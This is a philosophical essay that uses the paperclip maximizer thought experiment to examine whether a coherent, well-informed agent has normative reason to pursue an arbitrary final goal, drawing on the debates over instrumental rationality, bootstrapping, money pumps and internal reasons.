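# Whether a coherent agent has reason to pursue an arbitrary final goal

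## The question and the distinctions it needs

The philosophy of practical reason is the study of what agents have reason to do and what makes their choices rational. Much of it concerns the status of ends. Reasoning can show people how to get what they want, but philosophers have long disputed whether it can also show that they want the wrong thing. In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Immanuel Kant took radically different views of reason's role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) recounts how philosophers have turned, over the past sixty years, from reason as a faculty to reasons in the plural, meaning the considerations that guide or justify what someone does.

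The paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible, illustrates the dispute about ends unusually clearly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), alongside artificial minds that care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. Suppose that this agent has no false beliefs and knows what wire costs, how furnaces fail and how people will react to its factories. Suppose too that its plans and preferences fit together perfectly. Does it then have most reason to make paperclips, or is it only efficient at making them?

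A human who gave up everything for paperclips would be a less clear example, because they would probably still want food, company and a good reputation, and a critic could appeal to those wants. Bostrom points out that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things even slightly, so a critic of the maximizer can't appeal to a hidden desire for something other than paperclips.

### Final goals and means

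A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer humans a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and their factories might look just like those of a paperclip maximizer, an agent that has paperclips as its final goal. But the people would want the paperclips for the money and would stop making them when the payments stopped.

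The agent has other goals, such as securing steel and learning metallurgy, but only as means to making paperclips, and it drops them when it learns of a better route. These means are easy to criticise. If the agent orders an alloy that snaps when bent, it has made a mistake by its own standards. It is much less clear what sort of fact could show the agent that it was mistaken to want paperclips.

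### Reasons, and most reason

The question about the maximizer concerns normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an act. These differ from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on, and from explanatory reasons, which are whatever explains why they acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him and his belief in it explains the killing, but nothing counts in favour of killing her.

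Both sides can accept that the maximizer has motivating and explanatory reasons. Its motivating reason for buying steel is that steel makes good paperclips, and its goal explains why that fact moves it. The dispute is over whether the fact that an act will produce paperclips counts in favour of the act.

Talk of "instrumental reasons" can hide that dispute. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* states the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes or the person would rather get wet. In this sense the maximizer has instrumental reasons to buy steel. Whether those reasons are normative is a separate question. Philosophers often say that reasons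 "transmit" from ends to means, so if there is reason to achieve an end, there is reason to take the means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) observes that such principles are compatible with quite different views about which ends there is reason to achieve. They give the maximizer a reason to buy steel only if there is reason to achieve its goal, which is what is in doubt.

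Having a reason to do something also differs from having most reason to do it. A joke may be worth telling because it is funny, but the fact that it will embarrass someone may be a reason to keep quiet. An agent has most reason to do whatever the balance of all its normative reasons favours. So one could grant that the maximizer has some reason to make paperclips and still deny that it has most reason to, for example because its next factory would destroy a town.

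The balance of reasons need not favour a single act, because two options can tie. On a standard principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, an option is permissible if no alternative has reasons that outweigh the reasons for it, and required only if no other option is permissible. The entry also treats morality and prudence as separate "normative perspectives" whose verdicts can conflict. For example, giving a stranger a small benefit instead of taking a larger one yourself may be imprudent but morally fine. The phrase "most reason" suggests an overall verdict beyond these, which is a contested idea.

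### Coherence and responding to reasons

Calling an agent rational can mean that its attitudes fit together or that it responds correctly to its reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that the only way to do so is to press a certain button. If he intends to press it, his attitudes cohere, but it does not follow that he ought to press it. Someone who thinks that reasons come from what is independently valuable will presumably say that he ought not to.

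A coherent agent can also lack a reason for what it does in a more ordinary way, through ignorance. A woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin is coherent when she reaches for the tonic, but she has no reason to drink the mixture. Almost everyone can agree that her false belief is what went wrong. The maximizer makes no such errors, so its case isolates the disagreement about ends.

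Philosophers now often use "structural rationality" for coherence and "substantive rationality" for responsiveness to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes three features of judgments about coherence that matter here. They typically concern combinations of attitudes rather than single ones. They require no information about the agent's circumstances. And people can agree on them while disagreeing about which attitude is the bad one. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will both find him incoherent, though they would have him give up different beliefs. Some philosophers doubt that the two kinds of rationality are distinct, but the question about the maximizer is hard to state without separating them.

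Instrumental coherence is the fit of an agent's intentions, beliefs about means and preferences with one another, whatever their content. It has two parts.

The first part concerns intentions. An agent fails in it when, at one and the same time, it

- intends to achieve some end,
- believes that it will achieve the end only if it now intends a certain means, and
- does not intend that means.

The wording is careful so that it does not count coherent agents as incoherent. A maximizer that could get its steel by rail or by sea is not incoherent if it doesn't intend to use rail, because it doesn't believe rail is necessary. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt need not intend the pain, because she can pull the tooth without intending to cause pain, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. The word "now" is included because some intentions can wait. A first-year doctoral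 student who has formed no intention about the final paperwork is not yet incoherent.

The second part concerns preferences, including preferences between gambles. Expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty, rests on axioms about how preferences hang together. In the version due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern there are four:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent ranks at least one as no worse than the other.
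- Transitivity: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, in its view, as B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, then swapping A for B as a prize in a gamble, with the chances and the other prizes unchanged, never makes the gamble worse in its view.

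Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for gambles over a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent always ranks gambles by their expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the chance that the gamble $L$ gives of outcome $O_k$. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

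The usual defence of transitivity is that agents who violate it can lose for certain. Suppose the maximizer liked factory design B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly preferred A to C. It would trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a few paperclips for A, ending where it began with fewer paperclips. The other axioms are more open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about independence. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each side, so the two preferences together violate independence, but they don't strike everyone as irrational.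 We can leave open whether coherence requires all four axioms, since the maximizer satisfies them by stipulation. If satisfying all four does not show that it has reason to make paperclips, a weaker kind of coherence will hardly show it.

None of the axioms depends on what the outcomes are. An agent that ranks outcomes by paperclips can satisfy them, and so can one that ranks outcomes by grains of sand or human lives saved. The axioms also don't determine how much risk an agent should take to get more paperclips. Given a choice between 100 paperclips for certain and a 50% chance of 300 (otherwise none), an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips takes the gamble, because the gamble's expected utility is 150. An agent whose utility is the square root of that number takes the 100, because their utility is 10 and the gamble's expected utility is only about 8.7. Both agents are coherent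 and always prefer more paperclips to fewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls expected utility theory "a minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

### Possible, stable, justified

Three claims about the maximizer are easy to confuse. One is that such an agent is possible. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes this kind of claim: an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to require more. To illustrate the difference, he uses Derek Parfit's imagined hedonist, who cares about his future pains in the normal way except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this indifference is irrational. Bostrom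 takes no position on that, as long as everyone accepts that the man need not be unintelligent. Yudkowsky also says explicitly that the thesis is descriptive and implies nothing favourable about paperclips.

A separate claim is that the maximizer would keep its goal if it could change it. This is a prediction about what an agent would choose when it judges every change to itself by how many paperclips would result.

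The remaining claim is that the maximizer has normative reason to pursue its goal. The other two claims don't entail this without further argument, because an agent can exist and keep its goal through every opportunity to revise it while nothing counts in favour of what it does.

### An argument from coherence to reasons

There is nonetheless a natural line of thought that leads from the maximizer's coherence to its having most reason to make paperclips:

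1. The agent makes no factual mistake.
2. Its attitudes cohere.
3. An agent that acts against what it has most reason to do is either factually mistaken or incoherent.
4. So in pursuing its goal it does what it has most reason to do.

The word "factual" in (1) and (3) must exclude facts about reasons. Otherwise anyone who thinks that the maximizer has no reason to make paperclips could call its failure to see this a factual mistake, and (1) would assume what is at issue. So (1) covers what Yudkowsky calls "simple facts", which one can state without words like "ought" or "better". It should rule out ignorance as well as false belief. In an example of Judith Thomson's, flipping a light switch will badly burn a neighbour through an unforeseeable coincidence. Someone who flips it may never have thought about the danger, and so have no false belief about it, but still lack a fact that matters.

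Strictly, the first three steps don't quite establish (4). They show only that the maximizer does not act *against* what it has most reason to do, which would also be true if its options were tied or if it had no normative reasons at all. Reaching (4) requires the further assumption that there is something the agent has most reason to do. That assumption is substantial for an agent this strange, even though it looks harmless in everyday cases.

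Philosophers disagree about the argument at several points. Some hold that coherence alone gives nobody a reason to do anything, so even if (4) is true, (2) is not what makes it true. Subjectivists, who defend attitude-dependent theories, accept (3) because they think an agent's reasons are grounded in its own desires, values or evaluative judgments. On Sharon Street's version, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for an agent when the judgment that it is one survives scrutiny in light of the agent's other judgments about reasons. Objectivists, who defend attitude-independent theories, deny (3) because they think at least some reasons hold whatever an agent cares about, and that a coherent and well-informed agent can miss them. Constitutivists try to justify certain norms by showing that agents become committed to them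 simply by acting, as Katsafanas (2018) explains in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*. They deny that an agent with an entirely arbitrary goal could satisfy (2). Some philosophers also deny that "most reason" names one standard. On their view, the maximizer may do what its own goal favours and not what morality favours, and there is no further fact about which it really ought to do.

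## The view that coherence by itself gives no reasons

The argument from coherence to reasons starts from the premises that the paperclip maximizer makes no factual mistake and that its attitudes fit together. A number of philosophers think these facts don't imply anything about what the maximizer has reason to do. On their view, any reason to make paperclips must come from something other than the coherence of the agent that wants them. They can hold this view without claiming that paperclips are worthless.

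### Bootstrapping

The main argument for this view concerns bootstrapping, which means creating a reason to do something merely by deciding or wanting to do it. Suppose that people always have reason to take the known, necessary means to the ends they intend. Rippon (2011) points out in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* that reasons would then be too easy to come by. A man with a glass of petrol in front of him has no reason to drink it. But if he decided to fill his stomach with any liquid at all, and petrol was the only liquid he had, he would have a reason to drink it, even though only his intention had changed. Anyone could create a reason for any act in this way, since every act serves some end.

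Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, rejects the natural response that the man does have a reason, but a weak one that the damage to his stomach easily outweighs. Raz thinks that a would-be murderer who needs poison has no reason to buy it, not even a small one, just because he has made the killing his goal. John Broome agrees. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (2005), a comment on Raz's article in the same journal, he observes that an end may be pointless, stupid or harmful, and that adopting such an end doesn't give anyone a reason to pursue it.

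Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, gave the objection its best-known form in 1987, using a case that involves no wickedness. *One dogma of philosophy of action* (Smith 2015) recounts the case, in which an agent judges that the balance of reasons favours one end but, through weakness of will, decides on another. If that decision gave the agent a new reason to take the means to the chosen end, the new reason might tip the balance, and the agent would have turned a bad choice into a good one just by making it.

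*The Bootstrapping Objection* (Piller 2013) discusses at length a similar case from Broome. You are wondering whether to go to Paris. The reasons are slightly against going, but you miscalculate and decide to go. You then notice the mistake before you have spent anything on the trip. Surely you should change your mind. But if your intention were itself a reason to go, and the other reasons were close enough to balanced, it would follow that you ought to stick to your plan.

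David Sobel, another of Raz's commentators, describes the general problem in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (2005). If adopting an end automatically gave people reason to pursue it, nobody could adopt an end they had no reason to pursue, and deliberation about ends would have no wrong answers.

These cases are about decisions, but the maximizer may never have decided on its goal; it may have wanted paperclips from the moment someone switched it on. *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, Raz's reply to critics later that year (Raz 2005), gives a version of the objection that covers this possibility too. That someone has a goal is a fact about the world, like the fact that a certain tree leans north. The tree's lean gives Raz no reason to go north, so why should his intention to go north give him one? The intention is much more likely than the tree to get him there, but that makes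 it a better explanation of his journey without showing that anything counts in favour of going. The same goes for the maximizer's goal, however it acquired it. Defenders of attitude-dependent theories reply that desires, unlike bare intentions, can ground reasons, but that further claim needs its own argument.

### Narrow and wide scope

The bootstrapping objection doesn't explain why failing to take the means to one's ends looks like a fault. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, and she cheerfully says she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong whether or not the car is worth buying. Rippon calls people "clever" if they take the means to their ends, even worthless ends, and "obtuse" if they don't. A poisoner who never gets round to buying poison is obtuse, but if his end gives him no reason to buy it, it is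 hard to see what he has done wrong.

Broome and R. Jay Wallace developed an answer around the year 2000: the requirement applies to a combination of attitudes and can be met by changing any one of them. Let $E$ be an end and $M$ something that the agent believes it must now intend if it is to achieve $E$. There are two ways to write the requirement:

- Narrow scope: if you intend $E$, then you ought to intend $M$.
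- Wide scope: you ought to make it the case that, if you intend $E$, you intend $M$.

With $I$ for "you intend" and $O$ for "you ought to make it the case that", the difference is one of brackets:

$$\text{narrow: } I(E) \rightarrow O[I(M)] \qquad\qquad \text{wide: } O[I(E) \rightarrow I(M)]$$

The narrow requirement and the fact that you intend $E$ together imply that you ought to intend $M$. That is how the man gets his reason to drink petrol. The wide requirement doesn't imply this, because the conditional inside the brackets is true if you intend $M$ but also if you don't intend $E$. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, states the requirement as a choice between intending the means and not intending the end.

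Rippon compares the mistaken inference with one about necessity. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, then something is on the mat. But if the cat is in fact on the mat, it doesn't follow that something is necessarily on the mat, because the mat might have been empty. Likewise, the man with the petrol ought not to combine his intention to fill his stomach with a refusal to drink. It doesn't follow that he ought to drink, because he can also comply by giving up the intention.

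Suppose the maximizer intends there to be more paperclips, believes this requires ordering steel now, and doesn't intend to order any. It is incoherent, and it could fix this either by ordering the steel or by losing interest in paperclips. If it came to care only about counting grains of sand, and counted them efficiently, it would satisfy every requirement of coherence that it had satisfied before. So its coherence can't favour paperclips over sand, or over having no such goal.

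Mark Schroeder thinks that the wide-scope reading misses an asymmetry. Someone who takes the means to her end seems to satisfy the requirement, whereas someone who drops the end seems only to escape it. In *Instrumental Mythology* (2005), he compares a person who keeps a promise with one who persuades the other party to release her from it. Neither has done anything wrong, but only the first has done what she promised. Raz attributes the asymmetry to how people usually choose their ends. They have normally thought about some of the difficulties before settling on an end, so they already believe that it is worth the trouble. He says there would be no asymmetry if they took up an end without any thought for the means. The maximizer would no doubt regard losing its goal as much worse than ordering some steel, but that preference comes from the goal itself, because it would be judging the two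 remedies by how many paperclips they lead to.

### Whether a reason to be coherent is a reason for the means

The wide-scope requirement blocks the inference to "you ought to intend the means", but Raz argues that it doesn't block the weaker conclusion that you have *a reason* to take them. Suppose there is a reason to be coherent, that is, a reason either to give up $E$ or to do $M$. A reason is a reason to do whatever conforms to it, and doing $M$ conforms to this one. So anyone who intends $E$ has a reason to do $M$, and the murderer has a reason to buy poison. Raz finds that incredible, so he concludes that there is no reason to be coherent.

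The inference is more plausible than it may look. Schroeder gives the example of someone who has a reason to buy a gallon of milk in a shop that sells two brands. This person seems to have a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B, but no further reason to buy both. The same inference fails for "ought", because the fact that you ought to buy milk doesn't imply that you ought to buy brand A.

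Broome answers with a counterexample. You have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. Broome thinks you plainly have no reason to kill yourself. Raz grants that there is usually a very strong reason against killing oneself, but he argues that this doesn't show there is no reason for it. There might be a reason so weak that nobody would mention it. Rippon sides with Broome and thinks Raz misreads what it means to have a reason to do one thing or another.

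Suppose that Raz's inference is valid but that, contrary to his conclusion, there is a reason to be coherent. Then the maximizer has a reason to order steel. By the same inference, it also has a reason to give up paperclips, and Raz says the two reasons are equally strong as far as the requirement itself goes. Since the reason to be coherent supports abandoning the project as much as continuing it, it can't give the maximizer *most* reason to continue.

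### Why incoherence seems to be a failing

That leaves the question of whether there is any reason to be coherent at all. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, says the debate turned to this question after 2005, as philosophers came to see Raz's objections about means and ends as special cases of broader worries about coherence.

Broome distinguishes being required to do something from having reason to do it. Grammar requires a plural verb with a plural pronoun, and convention requires you to offer your right hand when you shake hands. Each sets a standard of correctness, but you can still ask whether you have reason to meet it. Broome calls the requirements from a given source *normative* only if, necessarily, whenever that source requires you to do something, you have reason to do it. For years he wrote as if the requirements of rationality were normative in this sense.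 In his comment on Raz, he says that he had been careless and that he knows of no convincing argument either way.

Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, argues that there is no general reason to comply with rational requirements. He begins with bootstrapping, since he denies that all of these requirements have wide scope. In a passage that Piller quotes, Kolodny supposes that he believes he has conclusive reason to have some attitude. It would then be irrational of him not to have it. If being irrational always meant going against a reason, his belief would be enough to give him a reason to have the attitude. He finds this absurd, since people could then hardly ever be wrong about their reasons. Kolodny adds that it is unclear what a reason to be rational would be. He also says that people typically don't treat the requirements of rationality as reasons, and in many cases couldn't.

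Raz illustrates this point with the example of John, who knows that the only way to get milk for his baby is to go to the shop. John's reason for going is that the baby needs feeding. It would be odd for him to count avoiding irrationality as a further reason to go.

Kolodny still has to explain why incoherence feels like a failing. On what he calls the transparency account, rational requirements govern how we respond to our own beliefs about reasons, and the pressure we feel comes from the reasons we think we have. John feels that he must go to the shop because he thinks the baby's hunger calls for it. He would feel the same if he were wrong and someone else had just fed the baby. An observer who knew the baby had been fed could understand why staying at home would seem wrong to John without thinking he had any reason to go.

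If the maximizer believes that paperclips are worth making, Kolodny's account applies to it in the same way. Leaving the steel unordered would seem to it like neglecting something important, whether or not paperclips are important. But the maximizer may have no beliefs about reasons and may just plan and act to increase the number of paperclips. In that case, nothing in the account implies that it would even seem to have a reason, however well the maximizer's plans fit together.

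Raz explains the failing as a malfunction. The woman who will never make an offer for her car has an "executive defect", a limitation on her ability to act effectively. The fault lies in how she gets from ends to intentions, and the outcome may be better than if she had functioned well, as when a murderer forgets the poison. Schroeder objects that if it is valuable to function properly, there must be some reason to do so on each occasion. It would then follow from Raz's own inference that there is a reason to take the means, so the murderer would again have a reason to take his.

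Raz replies that a capacity can be valuable without every use of it being valuable. Hearing is worth having, but it doesn't follow that every instance of hearing something has value. He thinks the capacity for reasoning is similar, so when someone's goal is murder, there is no value in being rational about the means. If he is right, one can admire the maximizer's ability to plan, and even think it a good thing for an agent to have, without thinking there is any reason for what it does with that ability.

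Sobel accepts this separation of reasons from rationality but doubts Raz's further claim that instrumental rationality is a "myth". Raz argues that people who fail to take the means to their ends are violating general standards, since dithering and weakness of will can also stop them from adopting an end in the first place. Sobel thinks that failing to follow one's own judgment is still a distinctive kind of mistake. He compares it to making an invalid argument, and compares being wrong about what is valuable to reasoning validly from a false premise. The comparison fits the maximizer well, because its practical reasoning is valid throughout but does not support the premise that there should be more paperclips.

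Sobel also favours an attitude-dependent theory, but as an account of what people have reason to do, not of what it takes to be rational. So someone can agree that coherence gives no reasons and still think that the maximizer has reason to make paperclips because of what it cares about. The bootstrapping objection rules out only one argument for that conclusion, the argument from coherence.

### Defences of bootstrapping

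The objection depends heavily on the intuition that the murderer and the petrol drinker have no reason *at all*. Schroeder argues that people are bad at judging such claims. When someone tells you there is a reason to do something, you assume they mean a reason worth considering, so if the only reason is very weak, saying there is one sounds false. His example is that you have a reason to eat your car. This sounds crazy, but slightly less so when he adds that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and less again when he explains that this is about as poor as a reason can get and that you shouldn't give it any thought. Perhaps someone whose aim is to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn also has a reason to count them that is just too weak to mention.

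Schroeder supports this with a case about evidence. Seeing Tom run out of the library with a book under his shirt gives you a reason to believe he stole it. That reason is weaker if Tom has an identical twin. It is weaker still if there is a third identical sibling, so the twin can't have destroyed it completely. Schroeder suggests that when a reason seems to vanish, it may only have become very weak. Similarly, the fact that an end is evil might reduce the reason to pursue it almost to nothing without removing it.

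This seems to me the best of the replies, but it isn't much help to the argument from coherence.

It works only if the surprising reasons are weak, and a weak reason settles what an agent has most reason to do only when nothing weighs against it. If the maximizer's next factory would destroy a town, then to show that the maximizer has most reason to build it, one would have to show that the town gives it no reason to stop, and its coherence doesn't show that. Rippon adds that a clever villain seems, in one way, just as rational as a clever philanthropist, which is hard to explain if the villain's skill consists in responding to reasons too weak to matter.

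Piller defends the idea that attitudes can be reasons by comparing them to promises. Promising to do something gives you a reason you didn't have before, and nobody complains that you made this reason out of nothing, since you didn't create the fact that promises give reasons. Intentions might work in the same way. Piller agrees that you should change your mind in the Paris case, but he thinks this is because your intention was irrational. A man's belief that he is the King of France does nothing to support his belief that France is a monarchy. This shows that irrational attitudes can't make other attitudes rational, not that beliefs never support other beliefs. Piller would therefore let attitudes count as reasons provided that there is nothing wrong with the attitudes themselves. Whether the maximizer's goal gives it reasons would then depend on whether there is something wrong with wanting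 only paperclips, and Piller's argument leaves open how to decide that.

Smith calls the bootstrapping objection "probably the closest thing there is to dogma" in the philosophy of action. He complains that its defenders generalise from defective cases, such as evil and weak-willed intentions, to all intentions. An intention that comes from sound deliberation might be different, especially when the reasons are evenly balanced. Smith finds it quite plausible that a decision can then break the tie.

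Ties between equally good options also raise a difficulty for Raz's side. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, argues that theories on which reasons for the means come directly from the reasons for the end have unacceptable implications when several options are permissible. Suppose that a holiday in Greece and one in Arizona are equally worthwhile and you have settled on Greece. You now seem to have a reason to look up ferries that you lack for looking up desert roads, even though your reasons for the two holidays haven't changed.

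Smith concludes only that philosophers should suspend judgment about whether intentions that come from sound deliberation are reasons. Even if they are, they serve as tie-breakers, so they could help the maximizer only if making paperclips were already about as well supported as the alternatives. Smith also reports that Bratman later defended a kind of bootstrapping. On this view, means-end coherence is part of governing oneself, and people have reason to govern themselves. That would give some agents a reason to be coherent, but the reason would come from the value of self-government.

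### What a money pump proves

Many people who think coherence matters would appeal less to intuitions about fault than to the losses incoherence causes. The standard illustration is a money pump, a series of trades like the one in factory designs that would leave a maximizer with intransitive preferences short of paperclips. Imagine a woman who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She will pay 10 cents to swap any slice for one she prefers, and she starts with a slice of mushroom and five dollars.

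She pays 10 cents to swap mushroom for pineapple, 10 cents to swap pineapple for onion, and 10 cents to swap onion for mushroom. She now has the slice she began with and $4.70. After sixteen rounds she has the mushroom slice and 20 cents. Two more swaps leave her with an onion slice and no money, although she prefers mushroom to onion and could have kept the mushroom slice and the $5.

She is worse off by her own preferences, because she prefers having more money. But the argument depends on how she trades. If she knows that exactly three swaps are on offer, and that refusing one ends the series, she can reason backwards. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave her with mushroom, which she likes less than the pineapple she would have after the first. She therefore takes the first swap and refuses the second, which leaves her with a slice of pineapple and 4.90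 dollars. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps for agents who look ahead, and they dispute what those pumps assume.

If some such pump works, it shows that something is wrong with her three preferences taken together, but not which one to change. With three toppings, there are eight ways to strictly prefer one topping in each pair. Two of these are cycles, and the other six rank the toppings from best to worst. The pump counts against the cycles but gives no reason to choose one ranking over another. The maximizer's preferences already form a ranking, so it is safe from pumps of this kind, but so is an agent that ranks outcomes in the reverse order and wants as few paperclips as possible.

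Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has asked whether the argument even gives incoherent agents a reason to become coherent. After one round the woman has lost 30 cents, which is bad by one of her preferences. But she regarded each swap that led to the loss as an improvement. Why should she reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements?

Grace's worry is sharper for an agent that is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. It will swap two dollars for an apple and then the apple for one dollar, so in effect it is indifferent between one dollar and two. With more such trades, it can get from almost any combination of apples and money to any other. Such an agent can equally conclude that becoming more coherent would be an improvement or that becoming less coherent would be. Grace notes that people do seem to become more coherent over time,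 and asks why.

One could answer that the woman probably cares more about her money than about toppings, and would give up her circular preferences once she noticed what they cost her. Most people probably would, but this answer depends on which of her preferences is stronger, not just on the fact that they conflict. If she has a reason to reform, it seems to come from the importance of what she stands to lose.

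### Whether consistency can be neutral about ends

The woman could also defend herself by denying that her preferences are circular. She might regard onion pizza when the alternative was pineapple as a different thing from onion pizza when the alternative was mushroom. *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (Broome 1993) develops this kind of defence into a dilemma for the moderate Humean, who thinks that reason requires our preferences to be consistent but that no preference is irrational because of its content. Anyone who calls the maximizer fully rational just because it is coherent holds a view of this sort.

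Broome gives the example of Maurice, who is offered two options at a time. He prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing mountains to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to violate transitivity. Maurice replies that they don't, because staying at home is really two different options, one cowardly, when the alternative is mountaineering, and the other merely restful, when the alternative is Rome.

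If Maurice may draw this distinction, anyone may draw others like it. We can describe each of any three options together with the alternative that the agent turned down. The three choices between pairs then involve six different outcomes, and no outcome appears in more than one choice. Transitivity constrains preferences only when two comparisons share an outcome, so no pattern of choices between pairs could violate it. People whose preferences in the Allais paradox violate independence can remove the violation in the same way, by saying that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than simply getting nothing. If agents may always distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, the consistency axioms exclude no pattern of practical choices.

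The other option is to limit which differences between outcomes count. Broome proposes that we treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. To call Maurice inconsistent, we would then have to say that it is irrational for him to care whether he stayed at home out of cowardice. Whether or not that is right, it is a judgment about the content of a preference, which a moderate Humean is not entitled to make.

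A Humean could try counting two outcomes as different if the agent prefers one to the other. Consistency would still rule out some preferences. Maurice prefers restful staying at home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to cowardly staying at home, so he must prefer the restful kind of staying at home to the cowardly kind. But he can never face a choice between these two, because each is defined partly by what he turned down. Broome doubts that a Humean can explain what having such a preference amounts to when no choice could reveal it. This part of his argument is less decisive, since people do have feelings about situations they could never choose between, and Maurice's shame might be evidence enough of his preference. Even so, he could satisfy the remaining requirement simply by feeling ashamed of staying at home when he has turned down the mountains.

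The maximizer is still coherent. It cares only about the number of paperclips, so its preferences are consistent however finely we divide up the outcomes. But the dilemma is a problem for anyone who argues that this consistency gives it reason to make paperclips. If every distinction between outcomes is allowed, consistency is trivial, because any agent's choices can count as consistent. If only some are allowed, we are already judging which differences are worth caring about, and we can fairly ask whether the difference between more paperclips and fewer is one of them.

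## The view that an agent's own attitudes give it its reasons

Defenders of attitude-dependent theories think that whether something is worth caring about depends on whose reasons are in question. Most people hardly care whether there are a million paperclips or a million and one, but a paperclip maximizer cares about that difference and nothing else. On these theories, such attitudes give an agent its reasons, so the maximizer has reason to make paperclips. Since nothing it cares about weighs against making them, this is also what it has most reason to do.

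### Matters of taste

Applied directly to paperclips, this view seems merely to assert what is in dispute. *How to be a Subjectivist* (Sobel 2017) starts with easier cases. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and knows what both are like, has a reason to choose the chocolate because she likes it better. It would be odd to look for a feature that makes chocolate better for everyone and conclude that people who order vanilla have missed it.

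Sobel draws from such cases what he calls the Minimal Resonance Constraint, which says that in matters of mere taste, an option benefits someone only if it appeals to them in some way, at least when they are rational and aware of what it is like. Peter Railton had made a much broader claim, that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose it might not engage them at all. Sobel agrees but thinks it is too controversial to use as a premise. The narrower claim is hard to deny. Sobel says that people who do deny it usually have cases from outside matters of taste in mind, and assume that if attitudes have no authority there, they have none anywhere.

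If attitudes ground some reasons, why shouldn't they ground the maximizer's? The maximizer is no more mistaken about what paperclips are like than the woman is about chocolate. But she will enjoy the ice cream, while the maximizer may enjoy nothing, and an objectivist could say that enjoyment is good whoever has it. Sobel thinks that attitude-independent accounts of taste keep failing because they leave out whether the option appeals to the person. But he doesn't claim that the ice cream case settles the harder ones. He lists two cases where subjectivists are on the defensive: John Rawls's man who wants to count blades of grass, and Allan Gibbard's coherent anorexic who would rather starve than be plump enough to live.

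Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, offers a different kind of support for this view. One of his critics, Yifan Sun, has a reason to phone his mother when she is expecting a call, but not when she is taking a nap. Jurjako thinks the natural explanation for why Sun has this reason and Jurjako does not is that Sun cares about her. An objectivist can reply that it is a necessary truth that anyone in Sun's position has a reason to call. Jurjako finds it puzzling that necessary truths, which don't depend on people, should match so closely what people happen to care about and come with weights already suited to their decisions. This puzzle doesn't arise if reasons come from people's concerns.

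The example is less clear-cut than Jurjako suggests, because the son's reason might come from the relationship itself. Many people would say that a son who had stopped caring about a kind and lonely mother still had a reason to ring her. But the maximizer has no relationship with paperclips apart from wanting them, so if it has a reason to make them, that desire is the obvious candidate for its source.

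### Williams on internal reasons

The modern debate starts with Bernard Williams's 1981 essay *Internal and External Reasons*. Williams uses "subjective motivational set" to mean everything in an agent that can move it to act, including desires, loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation. He argues that an agent has a reason to do something only if it could become motivated to do it by following a "sound deliberative route" from what is already in that set.

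Besides working out means, deliberation in this sense includes fitting several projects into one week, deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more, and working out what would make an evening entertaining for someone who only knows that they want to be entertained. It also includes correcting factual mistakes, as in Williams's example of a person who wants gin and mistakes a glass of petrol for it.

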